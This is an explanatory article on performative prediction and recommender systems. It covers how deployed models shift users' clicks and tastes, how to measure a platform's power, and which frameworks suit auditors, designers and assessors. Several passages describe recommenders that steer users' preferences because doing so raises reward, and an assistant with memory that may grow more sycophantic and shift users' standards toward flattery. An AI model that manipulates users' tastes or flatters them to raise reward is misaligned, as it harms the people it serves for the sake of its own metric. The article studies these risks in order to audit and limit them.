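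The designer has to decide how long is too long, and the system has to observe when people stop. The method limits time rather than influence, so a feed could still change someone's tastes through many short sessions. All the results come from synthetic users, and some of them stayed addicted under difficult conditions.

### How much can a platform move people?

Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. Fybish and Susnjak suggest placing each use of a model on a grid, with the strength of its influence on one axis and the good or harm that results on the other. Both proposals need a way to measure how strong the influence is.

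Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define one. For each action a firm could take, such as deploying a different algorithm, they consider how far each person's data would move:

performative power = largest value over all actions of [average over people of E(distance between a person's data now and after the action)]

If the invented feed currently shows only news and could switch to any mixture, its power over the click rate on clips is 0.7. If clips could make up at most a fifth of the feed, its power would be 0.14. An investigator doesn't have to find the most powerful action, because the effect of any single action is a lower limit on the feed's power. The investigator also doesn't have to know what the firm is trying to achieve.

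Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little from steering its users and does nearly as well by fitting its model to existing data. In their market model, a monopoly that personalizes its decisions has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can each have none.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly selected whether and how to rearrange the results page before it appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

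| Change to Google's results page | Effect on clicks on Google's first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | From 43% to 24% of clicks, a loss of 44% |
| Moved down two places | A loss of 63% |
| Moved down one place, with ads and shopping boxes above or beside the results | A loss of 66%, compared with first place and no ads or boxes |

The last row covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The participants were acquaintances and other people the researchers contacted directly, so they may not be typical. But the European Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK.

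The first result got the most clicks in every arrangement. If a search engine evaluated its ranking by clicks alone, several different rankings would therefore appear correct, which makes each of them close to performatively stable. Google's order did partly reflect relevance, since its top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

The experiment measures power over clicks, but it can't detect a preference shift because the design assumes that changing one search doesn't affect how the person behaves in the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small to make that assumption plausible. Measuring power over preferences would take a months-long experiment like the one suggested earlier for feeds.

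### Compared with what?

Apart from the paired recommender, every method here for limiting shifts compares users with how they might otherwise have turned out. The choice of this baseline can completely change how a shift is judged. In the invented feed, a user's taste for clips is 0.74 after 14 clips in a row.

| Baseline | Taste for clips under the baseline | Shift caused by the feed |
|---|---|---|
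| The person's earlier self | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Random feed from a stock that is half clips | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Random feed from a stock that is nine tenths clips | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| No feed, so the person uses a rival that shows only clips | 0.74 | 0 |

**The earlier self** is the easiest baseline to use, because the platform only needs a past estimate of the user's preferences. But this baseline counts all growth as a deviation, and the platform has to pick a date for it. If that date comes after years of use, the feed may already have shaped the earlier self. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

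**A random feed** removes the algorithm's selection but still draws on whatever content the platform has. If creators have made mostly clips because the algorithm rewarded them, a random feed will be mostly clips too. It can also change preferences itself. Suppose a system chooses items using only the preferences its user would have developed under the half-and-half random feed. It starts with news, then switches to clips at the 20th item, because by then a user of the random feed would click on more than half of them. But its actual user has seen only news and would still click on just 20% of clips. Carroll and colleagues present the random feed as a stand-in for an ideal that nobody can observe, in which people know about all the content and choose freely from it.

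A shift can be compared with what would happen with **no system**, but people would then do something else with their time, and researchers can only sometimes estimate what. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied more than 4,000 Amazon products that had a sudden surge in visitors while the products recommended beside them did not have a surge of their own. Extra visits to the recommended products during a surge therefore probably came from the recommendations. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway, because people would have found the products by other routes. This gives a baseline for visits to a shop, but not for what people would have come to like.

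Choosing a baseline is even harder for AI assistants than for feeds, because a random feed is usable but an assistant that gave random answers would be useless. An assistant could instead be compared with an older version of itself, a human adviser or no advice at all, but each comparison would give a different estimate of its influence.

A designer can rely less on any one baseline by using several. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the unpenalized reinforcement learner caused shifts that were far from both safe shifts, which is a stronger warning than being far from only one. But when the baselines disagree, as in the table above, the designer has to decide which comparison matters. Hardt's calculation from three successive models gives another baseline, but only after the models have been deployed.

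### Who is in a position to check?

Predicting a shift before release requires the platform's logs and the new policy, which outsiders rarely have. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all popular recommenders are proprietary, and that companies have a perverse incentive not to look for manipulation that could embarrass them. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), most audits infer what an algorithm does from its outputs. That audit examined X's code directly, but only the part X had published.

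The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some choice over how platforms rank content. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that early audits found limited compliance with these rules and large gaps between the ranking criteria that platforms document and what outside researchers can observe. These audits examine ranking and user choice, which are easier to check than changes in what people want.

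Regulators have measured how the ranking of search results influences clicks. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and based its case partly on an analysis of how a result's position affects traffic. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. An experiment on Bing for the same investigation had to stop after a week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse for users.

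Browser extensions let researchers run such experiments without a platform's permission. The extensions can rearrange what a live system shows to people who agree to take part, but they can't test a policy the company hasn't released.

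## What does each framework assume, and what does it cost to use?

A researcher with a browser extension can measure how people respond to a few rearranged feeds. This gives them enough data to estimate a distribution map at a few points, but far too little to train a long-horizon recommender. The right framework therefore depends on what data the researcher can get and what they want to know.

### Performative prediction as a decision process

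Kehrenberg and colleagues show how to write performative prediction as a Markov decision process. Each action is deploying a whole model. The distribution map gives the transition, because it determines which data follow. The reward is the negative of the model's loss on those data. A step lasts from one deployment to the next, perhaps several weeks, whereas a step in a reinforcement-learning recommender usually covers one recommended item or list.

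In the basic version, how people respond depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. This makes the task closer to a bandit problem in which each possible setting of the model's parameters is an option.

The stateful version is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, with the current data distribution as the state. But Brown and colleagues look for the one model that would do best if the platform kept it forever, while a reinforcement-learning policy can choose a different action in each state. If people get bored with clips and then recover, such a policy could switch from a clip-heavy model to a news-heavy one and back.

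### Learning from the whole dataset

A standard bandit algorithm sees only a score for the option it tried. A platform sees the clicks themselves, and it knows the formula for the loss, so it can calculate what loss any other model would have had on the same clicks. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use this to put limits on the loss of models that the platform has never deployed. If it has deployed φ and is considering θ, then

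PR(θ) differs from Risk(θ, D(φ)) by at most L × ε × (distance between θ and φ)

As before, ε is the sensitivity and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Someone who saw only φ's score would need a wider margin, because the loss also changes with the model.

In the invented feed of news and clips, L is 1, ε is 0.7 and the slope of the loss in the prediction t is at most 2. Suppose the platform deploys t = 1 and t = 0.5 and measures losses of 0.10 and 0.25, respectively. If it uses only these scores, the margin is 2.7 per unit of distance, and it can rule out only predictions between about 0.44 and 0.56. Using the clicks reduces the margin to 0.7 and lets the platform rule out every prediction below 0.8. For example, a prediction of 0.7 would have had a loss of 0.27 on the data from t = 0.5. Its loss when deployed can be lower than that by at most 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it must be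 at least 0.13, which is worse than the 0.10 measured at t = 1.

Jagadeesan and colleagues evaluate learning by performative regret, the total amount by which the deployed models' losses exceed the loss of the performatively optimal model. This is a stricter standard than the regret in Farina and Perdomo's results on mixtures, which compares all models on the data that people actually produced. A platform that settles on the feed's stable prediction has no regret by Farina and Perdomo's measure, but its performative regret grows by 0.122 every round.

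Over T deployments, their algorithm's performative regret grows at most roughly as

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d reflects how many directions there are in which the model can vary and still be nearly optimal. The second term is the price of influence. If people don't respond to the model, it disappears, and cutting the average regret to a tenth takes about 100 times as many deployments whatever d is. If they do respond, the same improvement takes 1,000 times as many when d is 1 and a trillion times as many when d is 10. The guarantee for a standard bandit method has this steep dependence on d even when people don't respond at all.

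The algorithm works even if the performative risk doesn't have a single valley. This suits the feed, where the risk curve is a hill. But the platform has to know upper bounds on L and ε before it starts. The √T term also omits a factor for the complexity of the model class, and when that factor is very large, a standard bandit method may have the better guarantee.

### When the policy changes the rules

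Reinforcement learning normally assumes that rewards and transition probabilities stay the same whichever policy is deployed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both depend on the deployed policy. The definitions of stable and optimal models carry over to policies.

The paper's example has one state and two actions, which we can call news and clips. If news makes up a share s of the feed, each news item yields a reward of 0.5 − 0.2s and each clip yields 0.5 + 0.2s. A feed of clips alone is stable and yields 0.5 per item. In a feed with a quarter news, each news item yields 0.45 and each clip 0.55, for an average of 0.525. Retraining would abandon this better mixture because clips yield more than news, even though they do so only when the feed also shows news.

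The invented feed fits the same form once users' tastes have settled. Showing only news is stable because users then rarely click on clips. Showing only clips is also stable, and it is optimal. A learner that starts with news and retrains on current click rates will stay with news. A long-horizon learner whose state includes the user's taste will switch to clips, because it can plan to change that taste. So whether training rewards steering users depends partly on whether the modeller treats taste as part of the state or as part of the environment's rules.

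Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and training penalizes policies that concentrate on a few actions. With a single state, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, the proof requires a penalty above 2,400. At that level, the best policy chooses between two actions with almost equal probability, even if one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. In experiments on a small grid, where other agents could override the learner's moves, a penalty of 1 was enough unless those agents reacted very abruptly. The required penalty is therefore probably far larger than necessary, but a designer who uses a smaller one has to test whether retraining converges.

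Data are also harder to get than in performative prediction, because the platform sees the changed environment only through the policy it is running. If the feed never shows clips, the platform can't learn from its logs that people have come to like them. The proof assumes that the deployed policy at least occasionally takes every action the best policy would take. Even then, halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as much data per round. The theory also covers only environments with a finite list of states and actions. If a neural network replaces that list, a stable policy might not exist.

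*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) adds memory, so the environment's rules depend on both the policy and the previous rules. When the rules change slowly, the ordinary method needs more retraining. By the paper's formula, a platform that retrains every round needs 5.6 times as many retrainings when the carry-over from one round to the next is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. The paper's own method keeps each policy for several rounds, then trains on data from all of them. With a carry-over of 0.9 and five rounds per policy, its guarantee can require only about a quarter as much data per round as a method that waits equally long but uses only the last round's data. It also converged significantly faster in simulations.

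All of these methods look for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes that goal and aims for the optimal policy instead. For a system that affects people's tastes, the optimal policy is also the one that steers those tastes most effectively.

### Deployments, data and computation

Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Such a platform benefits more from a method that needs few deployments than from one that needs little data.

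*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of retraining. Greedy deployment updates the model after every data point and releases it immediately. Lazy deployment makes many updates between releases and waits longer each time. Both converge under the condition from the original 2020 theorem.

Greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many releases and 100 times as much data to cut the remaining squared error to a hundredth of its value. Lazy deployment needs only 10 times as many releases, but about 1,000 times as much data, if its waiting time grows with the square of the number of releases so far. In simulations, greedy deployment did better when people responded weakly to the model, and lazy deployment did better when they responded strongly. The theory suggests this is because greedy deployment relies on the curvature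 of the loss, and influence offsets part of that curvature. In the invented feed, influence reduces the curvature from 2 to an effective 0.6, so greedy deployment eventually needs about 11 times as much data for the same guarantee.

Greedy deployment also assumes that the next data point already reflects the latest model. In the feed, tastes take about 44 items to settle, so that assumption would be false at every step. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add that making users adapt to a new model imposes a social burden, which is another reason to release fewer models.

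Farina and Perdomo's new method, from September 2026, needs far fewer releases than their earlier one. It looks for a stable mixture of models by repeatedly cutting down the set of candidates:

1. Deploy a model near the middle of the remaining candidates and collect data.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on those data. The slope shows in which direction a better fit lies.
3. Discard the candidates on the other side, and repeat.
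4. When few candidates remain, calculate offline how often to use each of the models already tried.

In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 for any prediction up to one half and 0 above it, so no single model is stable. The method first deploys 0.5, and because the outcome is 1, it discards everything lower. It then deploys 0.75, and because the outcome is 0, it discards everything higher. After ten deployments, the remaining candidates lie between 0.5 and 0.501. An equal mixture of the models at those two ends is within 0.0005 of stability. An earlier method by the same researchers, applied to retraining on all past data, mixes every model deployed so far and needs roughly 7,000 rounds to get as close.

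The loss has to be convex, meaning it curves upwards or is straight in every direction. For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments grows roughly as d × log(1/tolerance), and no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is below 1/d. The total amount of data grows as d/tolerance², or only as d/tolerance if the loss is strongly convex. If people respond weakly enough for ordinary retraining to converge, the platform can average the parameters to replace the mixture with a single stable model. Averaging also works at the exact threshold, where ordinary retraining can fail.

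This is a large improvement for a model with a few parameters. It helps much less with a neural network, which may have millions, because the number of deployments grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A neural network's loss also usually isn't convex, and Farina and Perdomo show that with a non-convex loss there may be no mixture that is even approximately stable.

### Exploring on real people

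These counts leave out the deployments' effects on users. In the invented feed, using two deployments to rule out most predictions meant showing some people only clips until they clicked on 90% of them. That deployment has zero performative regret because its model has the lowest loss of any.

Reinforcement learning needs more exploration, since it has to compare whole sequences. Suppose a platform's logs come from a feed that chose each item, news or clip, by coin toss. Only one session in 16,384 would start with 14 clips in a row. Comparing those sessions with ones that start with 14 news items takes about 650 users who saw the clips, so the platform would have to search roughly 10.6 million sessions to find them. An experiment would be much quicker, but it would deliberately raise 650 people's taste for clips from 0.2 to 0.74. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that any such optimization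 involves experiments on human subjects, and that technology companies don't have to meet the established ethical standards for them.

The alternative is to explore in a simulator. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish data from real deployments, which is hard to collect, from simulated data, which is easy to generate, and note that papers are often unclear about which they mean. Methods that need many rounds of retraining are practical mainly with simulated data. But someone has to build the simulator, and as far as they know, nobody has collected a distribution map by deploying many models in the real world. Fitting a simulator to more data reduces the error from having a small sample, but not the error from assuming the wrong kind of response.

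### The frameworks side by side

| | Performative prediction | Stateful version | Individual dynamics | Reinforcement learning | DR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit modelled | The data a population produces | The same, while people are still adjusting | One person's tastes | A system acting on a user over many steps | The different selves a person could become |
| Memory | None | The current data distribution | The user state | Whatever the designer puts in the state | The state and the current self |
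| Data needed | Data from several deployed models | Data from successive rounds | Repeated and partly random exposure of the same people | Varied sequences of actions, or a simulator | The same, plus every self's ratings of the same events |
| Solution sought | A stable or optimal model | A stable pair of model and data, or the best model to keep forever | A forecast of where tastes will go | The policy with the highest total reward | The best policy for a chosen judge |
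| Treatment of welfare | Only what the loss includes | Only what the loss includes | Usually the person's ratings, if anything | Only what the reward includes | Explicit, but someone has to choose the judge |
| Typical failure | Opposite shifts cancel out in an average | Effects that never fade don't fit | The update rule is wrong for some people | The system steers people because it pays | Nobody knows the ratings, or the selves disagree |

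The more detailed frameworks are easy to convert into simpler ones. A rule for how a person's tastes change can supply the transitions in a reinforcement-learning problem. If the modeller runs the same rule for many people until their tastes settle, the combined results give a distribution map. A DR-MDP becomes an ordinary decision process once someone decides how to score a person's history. Converting a simpler framework into a more detailed one requires new information, because many update rules can produce the same map and many sets of selves can produce the same clicks.

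### Auditing a retrained ranking model

Performative prediction is the best fit for a regulator who wants to know whether a platform that retrains its ranking model every month has changed what users click on. Its map from models to user behavior is measured only at the models the platform has tried. This is a serious limitation for a designer looking for the best model, but an auditor only needs to know about the models that were tried. The framework also assumes no psychological theory, which helps because a company could easily dismiss an audit that depended on a disputed rule for how tastes change.

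The auditor would ask for the old models and the data each one produced, then calculate every model's loss on every dataset. In the invented feed example, the stable prediction has a loss of 0.22 on its own data but 0.38 on data from users who have seen only news. A gap like this shows that users' behaviour has changed. To rule out a passing fashion as the cause, the auditor also needs a random group of users who stayed on an old model.

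If a model always makes the same prediction for the same kind of user, researchers also can't use its logs to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of being that kind of user. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this problem for predictions that affect only the outcome. Randomly changing a small share of the predictions, much as the browser extension changed Google's results, would solve it.

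The auditor should switch to the stateful version if users take longer than a month to adjust, because with the basic version the auditor would mistake an unfinished shift for the whole effect. For example, if the feed's users saw only seven items between retrainings, their tastes would have moved just 52% of the way to where they would settle under the latest model. If the auditor suspects that the model pushes some users one way and others the opposite way, following individuals is worth the extra data, because averages could hide both shifts. If the regulator is asking about tastes rather than clicks, the auditor would first have to return users from both groups to the same feed.

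### Designing a long-horizon recommender

Reinforcement learning is the natural choice for a recommender that a company will judge by whether users are still using it in six months. The clickbait example is the best argument for it, because a framework without later steps can't represent a harm that arrives later. Reinforcement learning also lets the designer check the incentives before launch. In the invented feed, the calculation that favours clips from the 14th item takes a few lines and can be done without showing any user a clip.

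The accuracy of that calculation depends on the rule for how tastes change, so the designer also needs a model of individuals. A rule with two or three adjustable numbers can arguably be fitted to short sequences, which avoids the search through 10.6 million sessions. Such a rule is also easier to inspect than a neural network. Since nobody knows which rule is right, it is safer to test each policy under several plausible rules, such as mere exposure and biased assimilation, and reject it if any of them predicts a large unwanted shift.

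Gilbert and colleagues argue that choosing the reward often amounts to a public policy decision. They propose that designers publish "Reward Reports" that record what feedback the system uses, which measures of success the designers considered, why they chose its states, actions and rewards, and when they will revise those choices. For a recommender, the report should include the horizon and whether the user's tastes are part of the state.

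Several facts could change the choice of framework. If creators respond to the new policy by making more clips, the rules the designer learned before launch will go out of date, so performative reinforcement learning describes the problem better. If the effects of a recommendation end with the session, as they may have in the comics experiment, a model of boredom with a one-session horizon is enough. A company without varied data that can't justify experiments has a good reason not to build a long-horizon system.

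### Assessing an assistant with memory

An assistant that remembers its users is hard to assess for a different reason. The obvious measure is user satisfaction, and the assistant may have changed what satisfies its users. Of the five frameworks, only the DR-MDP represents this directly. Solving it for a real person is impractical, because someone with 20 yes-or-no traits could be any of about a million selves, and nobody will learn a million reward functions. Assessors can still use the framework to decide what to measure, which is how different selves rate the same events.

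An assessor could approximate this by asking people to rate a fixed set of conversations before they start using the assistant and again some months later. Suppose users with the memory feature raise their rating of a flattering conversation from 4 to 7 out of 10, while a randomly chosen group without the feature goes from 4 to 5. Memory would then account for 2 of the 3 points. A satisfaction survey would record only that users had become happier with flattery, whereas the fixed conversations would show that their standards had moved. The ratings alone couldn't show whether users had come to believe something different about what good advice looks like or had changed what they value.

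If the earlier and later ratings lead to the same verdict on the assistant, the assessor can drop the DR-MDP and use an ordinary reward. If the verdicts differ, the assessor should report both, because averaging them would hide a choice about how much each set of ratings should count.

A defender of performative prediction could object that this is too elaborate. A company could randomly turn memory on for some users and compare the two groups, which takes less work and requires no theory of selves. That experiment is better for finding out whether memory makes the assistant more sycophantic or makes people use it more, but it can't show whether using it more is good for them. If the company also trains the assistant on rewards from whole conversations or longer periods, the assessor should add a reinforcement-learning analysis to find out whether changing the user would increase the reward.
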